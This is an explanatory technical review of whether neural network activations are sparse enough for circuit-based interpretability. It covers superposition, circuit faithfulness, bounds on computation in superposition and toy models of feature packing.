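# Whether Neural Network Activations Are Sparse Enough for Circuit-Based Decomposition

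## What sparsity, features and circuits mean in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give better outputs, and nobody designs the procedure that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out that procedure by examining the inside of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

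A neural network does not come with labeled parts, so it is hard to know how to break it down. Circuit analysis, one popular approach, assumes that a network contains many small mechanisms and that any one input needs only a few of them. On this view, a language model finishing a recipe should not need what it has learned about tax law. If the assumption holds, a researcher can explain a behavior by studying a handful of parts and ignoring the rest. But if most parts matter a little on every input, or if the parts keep interfering with one another, such an explanation leaves out too much. Which of these describes trained networks is an empirical question, though the answer depends a lot on how one defines "part" and "sparse".

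### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the vector's entries, processes them, and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own.

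Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call FFN (feed-forward network) layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on each token separately. The argument about sparsity is mostly about MLP layers.

In its older form an MLP layer has two weight matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes it as

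max(0, *x*W₁) W₂

where *x* is the vector from the residual stream. The matrix W₁ takes many weighted sums of *x*. The max, a function called ReLU, sets every negative sum to zero, and W₂ turns what is left into a vector of the right size to add back to the stream. Each of the hidden sums, after the max, is the output of one neuron: a single number, the neuron's activation. With ReLU, "inactive" has a plain meaning. The activation is zero and the neuron contributes nothing.

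Most current models use a different neuron. Shazeer tested gated layers, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them together after bending one of them. They beat the ordinary kind on most tasks, for which Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The variant called SwiGLU has become the most common; *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping neurons that a token does not need, names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the model families that use it. Write *g* and *u* for the neuron's two input vectors (the "gate" and the "up" vector). Its activation is then

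*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), with SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The neuron multiplies *a* by a fixed output vector and adds the product to the residual stream. The input changes the size and sign of this product but not the line it lies along, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

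SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. At *z* = 5 it gives 4.97, and at *z* = −5 it gives −0.03, which is small but not zero. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is zero only if one of its two weighted sums is exactly zero. This almost never happens, so practically all the neurons in a SwiGLU model count as nonzero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the largest share of activations that can be discarded, smallest first, while the model keeps at least 99 percent of its performance. By this definition, a neuron is inactive if leaving it out makes no real difference. The definition is sensible, but it depends on the chosen tolerance, so two studies with different tolerances can reach different conclusions about the same model.

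### Measuring damage

"No real difference" is usually judged by the model's loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0.69 nats when *p* is one half and 4.6 nats when *p* is one in a hundred. If the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1 percent less probability than before; if it rises by 0.1 nats, about 10 percent less. Many papers instead report the percentage rise in loss, which can make the change look smaller than it is. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, a 3 percent rise is 0.06 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by nearly 6 percent.

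To find out whether a component matters, a researcher ablates it, which means switching it off and running the network again. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, which removes the information it carried about this particular input but keeps its usual contribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, warn that zero ablation may push the network into states unlike those it normally reaches, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than the loss of the component.

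### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is in French or that the subject of the sentence is plural. Nobody has a more precise definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* without settling firmly on any, and Sharkey and colleagues still found the question open in 2025. The working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If "French" has the direction *v*₁ and "plural" has the direction *v*₂, a text with both properties produces the vector *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure how strongly each is present.

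The individual entries of the residual stream have no special status as directions to examine, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Interpretability researchers therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. Features are more likely to line up with neurons in such a basis, but this isn't guaranteed.

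Individual neurons often seem to respond to more than one feature, which makes them polysemantic. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. When features share a space this way, they interfere with each other, so that when one is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can cut off the small false signals that remain. Superposition therefore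 works only if features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to store features this way when the features are sparse enough.

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different, as the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features when there are enough neurons for all of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give units that each respond to only one feature. A neuron that responds to two unrelated features is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that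 a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition is the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, whose later layers it says suffered from ordinary architectural problems. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. That position is plausible because the stream is far more crowded than any single layer. According to Elhage et al. (2021), an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are 100 earlier neurons for every dimension they write to.

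### Circuits, and the tools for finding them

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one piece of the network's computation. Arora and colleagues define it as a sparse subgraph whose nodes are units such as neurons and whose edges are the causal influences between them. In one of their test cases, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after the sentence opening "The parents", and the circuit should explain the gap between the model's scores for the two words. Suppose the gap is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every candidate node is ablated. If ablating everything outside the circuit leaves a gap of 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating the circuit itself leaves a gap of 0.4, its completeness is 0.1, and lower is better despite the name. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use the same two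 tests but describe them as checking whether a circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary.

If neurons make poor nodes, researchers need another unit to use instead. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first identifying features and then tracing the circuits through which they interact. The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It draws these from a list that usually has many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions, and researchers hope that these directions will be features.

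A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can stand in for the layer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argue for transcoders on the grounds that the features sparse autoencoders find are typically mixtures of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes tracing a circuit through them intractable. Both tools only approximate the original, so a circuit diagram built from either omits part of what the network computes.

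Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones by simple addition, so multiplying the matrices between two units gives the direct effect of the earlier unit on the later one, even when their layers are far apart. This effect is called a virtual weight. For two neurons, it is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector with an input vector of the later one. It is almost never exactly zero, because two vectors in a crowded space are almost never exactly perpendicular. Some virtual weights therefore result only from this crowding. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from August 2026, defines interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

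### Three kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" can refer to three properties, and a network can have one without the others. Activation sparsity means that few units are active, or matter, on any one input. Researchers call the number of active units L0. Connection sparsity means that each unit connects to few other units, whatever the input. Weight sparsity means that most entries in the network's matrices are exactly zero.

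An example with six features, A to F, shows how the first two differ. Every input contains exactly two of the features, so the other four are silent and the activations are fairly sparse. But suppose every feature changes the effect of every other, so that A does one thing alongside B and another alongside C. The six features then form 15 pairs, each with its own link. Explaining a single input, such as one with A and D, takes two features and one link. Explaining the whole network takes all 15 links, because every pair occurs in some input, and describing what A does requires considering all five other features. If only the links A–B, C–D and E–F remain, the inputs are the same and L0 is still two, but the network splits into three parts that a researcher can study one at a time.

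Suppose a network of realistic size has 10,000 features, each linked to every other, and 100 of them are active on each input. A single input then involves 4,950 of the network's roughly 50 million links.

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are zero. If the units are neurons and individual entries of the residual stream, a zero weight is a missing link, so sparse weights guarantee sparse connections. But features can be sparsely connected even when the weights are dense. If the three separate pairs above lay along slanted directions, every entry of the matrix might be nonzero, although the features would keep their three links. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which, at the extreme, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. In their terminology, the popular mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLP blocks, are still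 dense because almost none of their weights are zero, even though most are unused on a given token.

Activation sparsity can be enough for circuit analysis of one input at a time. The more ambitious goal of reading a network's weights like source code also requires sparse connections.

### What a useful decomposition must satisfy

A sparse decomposition is easy to get and may teach us nothing about the network. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a large enough dictionary could, in the limit, give every data point its own entry, so that each data point activates only one entry (an L0 of 1).

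*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for methods that split up a network's weights. The decomposition should be faithful, meaning that its components add up to the original weights. It should be minimal, using as few components as possible to reproduce the network's behavior on any input. Each component should also be simple, with as little machinery as possible.

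Each condition rules out a kind of unhelpful solution. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and as minimal as possible, but explains nothing because the component is not simple. Treating each weight as its own component is faithful and very simple, but an input would need a huge number of them. A small substitute trained to give the same outputs is not guaranteed to be faithful, because it may compute them differently. Braun and colleagues stress that their notion of faithfulness is stricter than the circuit test, since different weights can produce the same behavior. However, faithfulness alone rules out little, because any set of components becomes faithful once one adds a last component containing whatever is left over. Only the other two conditions stop that remainder from being most of the network.

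One example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons across several layers and still be one component, a single direction in the space of all the weights. Removing that component changes the output when the fact is needed and should change nothing otherwise. Neurons in such a network could be active often and each take part in several components, even if each component is rarely used. Counting active neurons is therefore not enough to tell whether the network is sparse in the way that circuit analysis needs.

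### What the evidence has to answer

Whether activations are sparse enough is several questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The easiest aspect of sparsity to measure is how few parts of the network matter on any one input, but even here the share of neurons and the number of neurons can lead to opposite conclusions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that a bigger model may need a smaller share of its neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The share matters for saving computation, while the number matters for a person trying to follow the explanation.

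Neurons are the network's own units of computation in the sense that the network computes them one by one, but each may do several unrelated jobs. Learned features may look tidier partly because of the tool that produced them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list the observations that led researchers away from neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and single facts seem to involve many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reply that neurons are meaningful units after all, when judged by what they do inside circuits more than by the variety of texts that activate them.

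Features that share activation space may be hard to understand separately, because their overlaps could add up even if few are active and each is a real unit. Suppose a feature of strength 1 overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features active at the same strength. If the overlaps have random signs, the noise comes to about 0.5 and the feature can still be detected. If they all have the same sign, the noise comes to 5, which is too large for the feature to be detected.

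## Mathematical limits on circuits that share neurons

Whether overlapping features obscure one another depends on how much they overlap and how many are active at once. Both effects are easy to calculate for features that point in random directions, and the calculation gives a limit on how many features a network can carry from one layer to the next. The limit is much stricter when the network also has to compute with those features.

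### The noise from overlapping features

Suppose two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in *D* dimensions. Their overlap, or dot product, doesn't change when the space is rotated, so we can assume that one vector lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *D* entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square is 1/*D* on average. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√*D* in size, and it is negative as often as positive. In 1,024 dimensions, that size is 1/32, or about 0.03.

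To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. Suppose *k* other features are active, each with strength 1. Each adds its own small overlap to the reading. Independent errors partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up, so the *k* overlaps together have a mean square of *k*/*D* and the noise is about √(*k*/*D*). For *D* = 1,024:

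| Other active features (*k*) | Noise | Chance that an absent feature looks present | False alarms among 10,000 stored features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | about 1 in 5 million | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 5.5% | about 540 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 31% | about 2,800 |

The last two columns assume that the noise is normally distributed and that a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5. With ten active features, the noise causes no problems. With a hundred, false alarms outnumber real features by five to one, and with a thousand, the noise is as large as the signal.

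The number of stored features, *m*, matters only because more features mean more chances of a rare large error. The typical error, √(*k*/*D*), does not depend on it. The largest of *m* normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln *m*) times the typical one, so keeping all of them below 0.5 requires *D* > 8*k* ln *m*, or equivalently *m* < e^(*D*/8*k*). With ten active features, this allows about 360,000 stored features in 1,024 dimensions and more than 100 billion in 2,048. With a hundred active features, it allows fewer than four in 1,024 dimensions, so it would be better to use exactly perpendicular directions, which allow 1,024 features.

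The directions learned in training need not be random. They could work better than random ones if features that often occur together have perpendicular directions, and worse if the effects of many overlaps add up.

### From storing features to computing with them

A simple computation on two yes-or-no features is AND, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. One ReLU neuron can compute it, since max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do it with far fewer neurons if only a few features are active at once.

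In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. With 10,000 neurons, each reading any given feature with probability 1/20, about 25 neurons read both feature A and feature B. Their average output serves as the value of "A and B". If A and B are both present, all 25 fire and the average is 1. If A and an unrelated feature C are present but B is not, only the neurons that also read C fire. These are about one in twenty of the 25, so the average is about 0.05 when it should be 0. Each further active feature adds another error of about that size.

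A single neuron in this network takes input from about 50 features and responds to any of the 1,225 pairs they form. Nobody could work out what the network computes by examining neurons one at a time, even though it computes all the ANDs and they are easy to read off.

Hänni and colleagues count a feature as represented only if some fixed read-off vector *r* satisfies |*r*·*a*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x*, where *a*(*x*) is the activation vector, *f*(*x*) is the feature's true value (0 or 1) and ε is the permitted error. This is stricter than the usual test, which only requires that a flat boundary separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. They prove that two features can pass the usual test even when no further MLP layer can make their AND pass it, so a researcher may be able to detect a feature that the network cannot use.

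Their formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors. O(*x*) means "at most about *x*", Ω(*x*) means "at least about *x*", and a tilde, as in Õ(*x*), means that powers of the logarithm are also left out. If each of the *m* input features has its own input line, the number of neurons needed for all the pairs is Õ(1/ε²), so it grows only with powers of log *m*. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, their theorem gives Õ(√*m*/ε²), though their abstract gives a weaker bound of Õ(*m*^(2/3)). Both results assume that at most *s* features are active at once, where *s* stays fixed as *m* grows.

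The missing factors can be very large. To guarantee that no pair is unlucky, the proof for separate input lines uses about log⁸ *m*/ε² neurons. With natural logarithms and no constant factor, 1,000 features would need more than 5 million neurons even before dividing by ε², which is already ten times as many as the simple method needs. The example with 10,000 neurons suggests that a practical network could do without most of this margin, but the formulas can't be used to predict what a network of a given size can do.

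Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights represents all the pairwise ANDs. They take this as a sign that training could easily arrive at such a solution. It also means that being able to read an AND from a layer does not show that the network learned to compute it.

Errors from one layer become inputs to the next, so deep networks need a way to remove them. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that push each value back toward 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width *d* can imitate a logic circuit of width Õ(*d*^1.5) over many layers, provided that few of the circuit's values are 1 at any stage. This correction depends on knowing which values are allowed, so it would not work for a quantity that can take any value, such as an angle.

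### Why weights set the limit

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs by counting the bits required to specify what it computes. Suppose a network must compute a million ANDs, each of a pair chosen arbitrarily from a million features. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify each one and 39 million bits to specify them all. The weights must store all of this information. At 16 bits per weight, the network needs at least 2.4 million weights, and a square matrix with that many has about 1,560 rows, one per neuron.

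In general, computing *m*′ such outputs takes Ω(*m*′ log *m*′) bits of weights. With square matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, that means Ω(√(*m*′ log *m*′)) neurons. The bound holds for any activation function and any network structure with that many weights, even if the network sometimes makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the bound, using O(√*m*′ log *m*′) neurons and making no errors as long as few inputs are active at once. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, this formula gives about 20,000 neurons for a million ANDs, or about 50 ANDs per neuron.

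Hänni and colleagues use √*m* neurons to handle about *m*²/2 pairs, while Adler and Shavit's lower bound for that many outputs is more than *m*/2 neurons. The two results are compatible because they differ in what the weights have to record. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task that needs no list, and a read-off vector outside the network selects a particular pair. A trained model has to store which combinations matter, so Adler and Shavit's bound is more relevant to it.

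Adler and Shavit describe the gap between storing and computing as exponential. By the storage formula above, with ten features active, every 55 extra dimensions double the number of features that can be stored, no matter how many dimensions there already are. But each doubling of the number of arbitrary ANDs computed takes at least 41 percent more neurons.

Connection sparsity also matters. Adler and Shavit define a feature's influence as the number of outputs it affects. One of their methods gives each output its own channel, with the channels in superposition. It works when no input affects more than *m*′^(1/4) outputs, which is about 32 when there are a million outputs. They have other methods for ANDs whose inputs have more influence. But they show that OR, which is 1 if either input is present, can't be computed in superposition when an input's influence is too high. They expect influence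 to be low in many real models but did not measure it.

### Packing small networks into a large one

Real circuits do more than compute ANDs. A more general construction packs *T* small networks, each with *d* neurons per layer, into a large network with *D* neurons per layer. Because *D* is smaller than *Td*, some of the small networks must share neurons. At most *z* of them are active on any input, and the others receive zeros and should do nothing.

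Each neuron in a small network has several copies in the large network. Two small neurons share at most one large neuron, and they share none if they come from the same small network, since they are then likely to be active together. The construction gives each connection between two small neurons' copies a share of the weight between those neurons, and it adds the shares when several small networks use the same connection. The average activation of a small neuron's copies gives that neuron's activation.

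Suppose *D* = 1,000, *d* = 4 and each small neuron has six copies. The first neurons of any two small networks then have about a 14 percent chance of sharing a large neuron. If they do, the reading of one is off by a sixth of the other's activation. The mean square of this error is 0.144 × (1/6)² = 0.004, which is *d*/*D*. This average does not depend on the number of copies, but more copies reduce the worst-case error.

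In the first layer, each inactive network picks up noise from the *z* active ones, with a mean square of about *zd*/*D*. The second layer is worse. An inactive network has no activations of its own, but its weights are still in the matrix, and they pass on the noise that it picked up. Some of this ends up back in the active networks. There are *T* sources, each with noise *zd*/*D*, and each overlaps with a given active network by another factor of *d*/*D*. The total mean square is

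*T* × (*zd*/*D*) × (*d*/*D*) = *zT*(*d*/*D*)²,

and each further layer adds about as much again.

For the computation to work, this has to be well below 1, so *T* has to be well below *D*²/(*zd*²). Each layer has *d*² weights in a small network and *D*² in the large one. The small networks therefore cannot have more weights in total than the large one, though they can have more neurons. Doubling the large network's width makes room for four times as many small ones. Adler and Shavit's counting argument leads to the same conclusion, since the large network's weights have to specify everything the small ones do. If every small network must work on every input, not just on average, the limit on *T* falls to about *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

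The first published version of the construction calculated the noise correctly for one layer but not for several. Without any protection, the mean square of the error grows by a factor of *Td*/*D* with each layer. This factor is the ratio of the small networks' total neurons to the large network's, so it is greater than 1 whenever there is superposition. If it is 2.2, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 grows to 0.7 in five layers.

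The corrected version uses the flat part of the ReLU to stop this growth. It requires that small inputs have no effect on a small network when it is inactive. A neuron in the large network that only inactive small networks use then stays at exactly zero, so noise can travel only through neurons that some active small network is using. These must be a small fraction of the total, so each small network may use only a few of the large network's neurons. This helps circuit analysis, because it suggests that a network computing in superposition over many layers must have small circuits.

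Neurons can be active most of the time even if small changes in their input usually have no effect on their combined output. For example, two ReLU neurons can together compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1. When *x* is above 1, both neurons are active, but small changes in *x* don't affect the output because the changes in the two terms cancel.

### A hand-coded test with rotations

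Formulas without constants don't show whether the method works at practical sizes. A test of this used a large network whose weights were set by hand rather than by training. If its switch is on, each small network rotates a two-dimensional vector five times by its own fixed angle. If the switch is off, it outputs zero. Two of its four neurons carry the vector and the other two carry the switch. The switch is needed because rotation alone would turn a small noisy input into a noisy output of the same size.

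In the test, 557 small networks shared 1,000 neurons per layer, where only 250 would have fitted without sharing. An error of 1 is as bad as guessing the average. The average error stayed below 1 for four rotations when one small network was active, and for three rotations when two or three were active. The error of every small network stayed below 1 for only two rotations with one active and one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one small network failed immediately. The predictions were good while the errors were small. Once noise began to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons.

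By the paper's estimate, the method works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below about 0.004. The main test used 557 small networks, which gives 557 × (4/1,000)² = 0.0089, more than twice that limit. At the same width, the limit allows 0.004 × 250² = 250 small networks, the same number that fit without sharing neurons. The test therefore confirms the noise calculation but shows no useful superposition at this size.

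Wider layers do better. For small networks with only two neurons, the rule gives these limits:

| Width of large network (*D*) | Small networks without sharing (*D*/*d*) | Limit with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The advantage over separate neurons is 0.004 × *D*/*d*, which is twofold at a width of 1,000 and twentyfold at 10,000. These figures are extrapolations, because the rotation networks had four neurons each.

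The rule also leaves out how many small networks are active, and the test never had more than three active at once. At the limit of 0.004, the formula for the second layer gives noise of √(0.004*z*) when *z* networks are active, which is 0.06 for one, 0.2 for ten and 0.63 for a hundred. To keep the noise at its original level, *T* has to fall in proportion to *z*. At a width of 10,000, twenty active networks are then enough to cancel the twentyfold advantage, or about five under the stricter worst-case formula.

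A specially designed network can avoid noise entirely if exactly one circuit is active. *Ping pong computation in superposition* builds on the same setup but divides each layer's neurons into blocks and gives each circuit its own pair of blocks. The activations alternate between the two blocks, while a large negative bias silences all the others. With 100 blocks there are about 10,000 ordered pairs, each with its own set of connections, so the number of circuits again scales with the number of weights, though some extra neurons are needed to indicate which pair is in use. The post expresses skepticism about any design that tolerates noise between layers, because networks can greatly amplify small errors, which makes the constants in the formulas hard to determine. However, the ping pong design does not extend directly to several active circuits.

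### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Starting from toy models of this kind, Linsefors argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The claim applies to models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons: superposition everywhere would create too much noise; compression is much more necessary in the stream than among the neurons; the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits; and VPD, a method for splitting up a network's weights, yields fewer live components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

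The argument about noise depends on its assumption about how many circuits are active at once. In an MLP layer with 16,384 neurons and circuits of two neurons each, the 0.004 rule implies that sharing would allow 33 times as many circuits if one were active, but no more than without sharing if 33 were active. Real models probably have more than 33 active per layer. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, which would be nearly 3,000 per layer even if it had 100 layers. If each active circuit used 12 of them (two neurons with six copies each), about 240 circuits would be active in a layer. This is a rough guess, because nobody knows how to divide those neurons into circuits, but 240 is far above 33, which favors Linsefors.

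The comparison assumes ReLU neurons, but most current models use gated ones. If noise makes both of a SwiGLU neuron's input sums 0.1, its activation is about 0.005, whereas a ReLU neuron with an input sum of 0.1 would output 0.1. Gated neurons may therefore block noise from inactive circuits better than the constructions suggest. They don't protect active circuits in this way, because the noise then multiplies a large signal.

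The stream's greater need for compression is easier to accept, given how crowded it is, and the storage formula shows that carrying a feature takes little space. The neurons can also filter out the stream's noise as they read from it, but only if they add little noise of their own.

It is less clear whether error correction is worthwhile. Hänni and colleagues proved that it can work for yes-or-no values. Ignoring logarithms, their gain from *d* to *d*^1.5 would be a factor of 100 at a width of 10,000, which would justify using half the network's layers for correction. With the logarithms included, there may be no gain at this size. Linsefors's position is therefore a judgment about whether correction is worth the layers it uses in networks of realistic size, and none of the theorems rules out superposition among neurons.

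### More facts than neurons

The most obvious objection to Linsefors is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. If every fact needed its own circuit, those circuits would have to share neurons.

But facts need not be independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" have the same answer, so a neuron that adds "Paris" to the output can serve both. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at these unrelated inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, but it has a single effect on the output. They also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

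There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 100, so a modest number of neurons, each with one job, could in principle represent each fact with a different pattern.

Interference remains even when subjects share an answer. Suppose a "Paris" neuron reads the sum of *n* subject directions from a stream of *D* dimensions. By the same reasoning as before, *k* unrelated active features add noise of about √(*nk*/*D*). With 4,096 dimensions, 100 subjects and ten unrelated features, the noise is 0.49, about half the signal. A model that stored thousands of facts about Paris would have to divide them among many neurons or detect a broader property the subjects share.

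An MLP can also store facts by sharing neurons among them. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the weights of an MLP that stores *F* facts in about *F* log *F* parameters, which is the best possible rate. This MLP needs no training and can recall facts inside a transformer block. An MLP with 16,384 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has 134 million weights in its two matrices. Assuming base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of 1, that is enough for about 6 million facts, or about 360 per neuron.

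This is compatible with the argument about noise, because looking up a fact can take a single step. The worst errors in the packed networks appeared from the second layer on, when noise from inactive circuits came back into active ones. A lookup can finish before that happens, and its answer only has to score higher than the other possible answers. Superposition among neurons is therefore most plausible for stored facts and least plausible for long chains of independent computations. Linsefors's claim covers both but is much better supported for the chains.

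### Assumptions about data and training

All these results assume that only *s* features or *z* circuits are active at a time, and show what a network could do in that case. Whether text breaks down into parts that are so rarely needed together is an empirical question, and nobody can measure *z* in a language model without first knowing what its circuits are.

The calculations also treat the circuits as independent, which real ones probably aren't. Processing a sentence about a French football match requires knowledge of France, football and grammar at once. Circuits that do similar work may interfere in the same direction each time, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. But related circuits can also share components, which reduces the number a network has to hold. The formulas include neither of these opposing effects.

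Training may not find good weights even when they exist. The hand-built network in *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* recognizes valid pairs of first and last names by computing in superposition, but a network trained on the same task used that mechanism only in part. In another early experiment, training a network with a single computational layer did not produce circuits that each used few neurons. It did produce them when the experimenter added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from an earlier layer.

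## Small trained networks where the right answer is known

Researchers can most easily see what training does with limited space in a network so small that they choose its features themselves. In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs from a known list of features, trained a network too narrow to hold them all separately, and looked at its weights to see which features it had kept.

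### From keeping a few features to packing many

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of *W* represents one feature as a direction, and the network uses the transpose of *W* to reconstruct the features. Training minimizes the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)², where the importance *I*ᵢ weights the error on feature *i*. A column's length is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it has dropped it.

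In one experiment, a small network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the five most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. As the inputs grew sparser, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. The same network without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity.

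*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a smaller case, in which two features, A and B, must share one dimension. Each is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only A and always outputs 0 for B, the average squared error is *p*. The network could instead store A as +1 and B as −1, so that *h* = A − B, and read A as ReLU(*h*) and B as ReLU(−*h*). This is exactly right unless both features are present, which happens with probability *p*². Then *h* is 0, the network outputs 0 for both, and the squared error is 2, so the average squared error is 2*p*².

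| Probability that a feature is present (*p*) | Error if the network drops B | Error if A and B share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The crossover depends on how important B is. If errors on B count only a tenth as much, the loss is 0.1*p* from dropping B and 1.1*p*² from sharing, so sharing is better only when *p* is below about 9 percent. Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity together in a similar two-feature network and found sharp boundaries between dropping the extra feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the extra feature the whole dimension.

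The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout of *h* can account for at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because it pushes the other feature's output below zero and the ReLU sets that output to zero. Three features in two dimensions can therefore be placed 120 degrees apart and each be read perfectly when active alone, but when all three are active they cancel to zero and can't be distinguished from an empty input.

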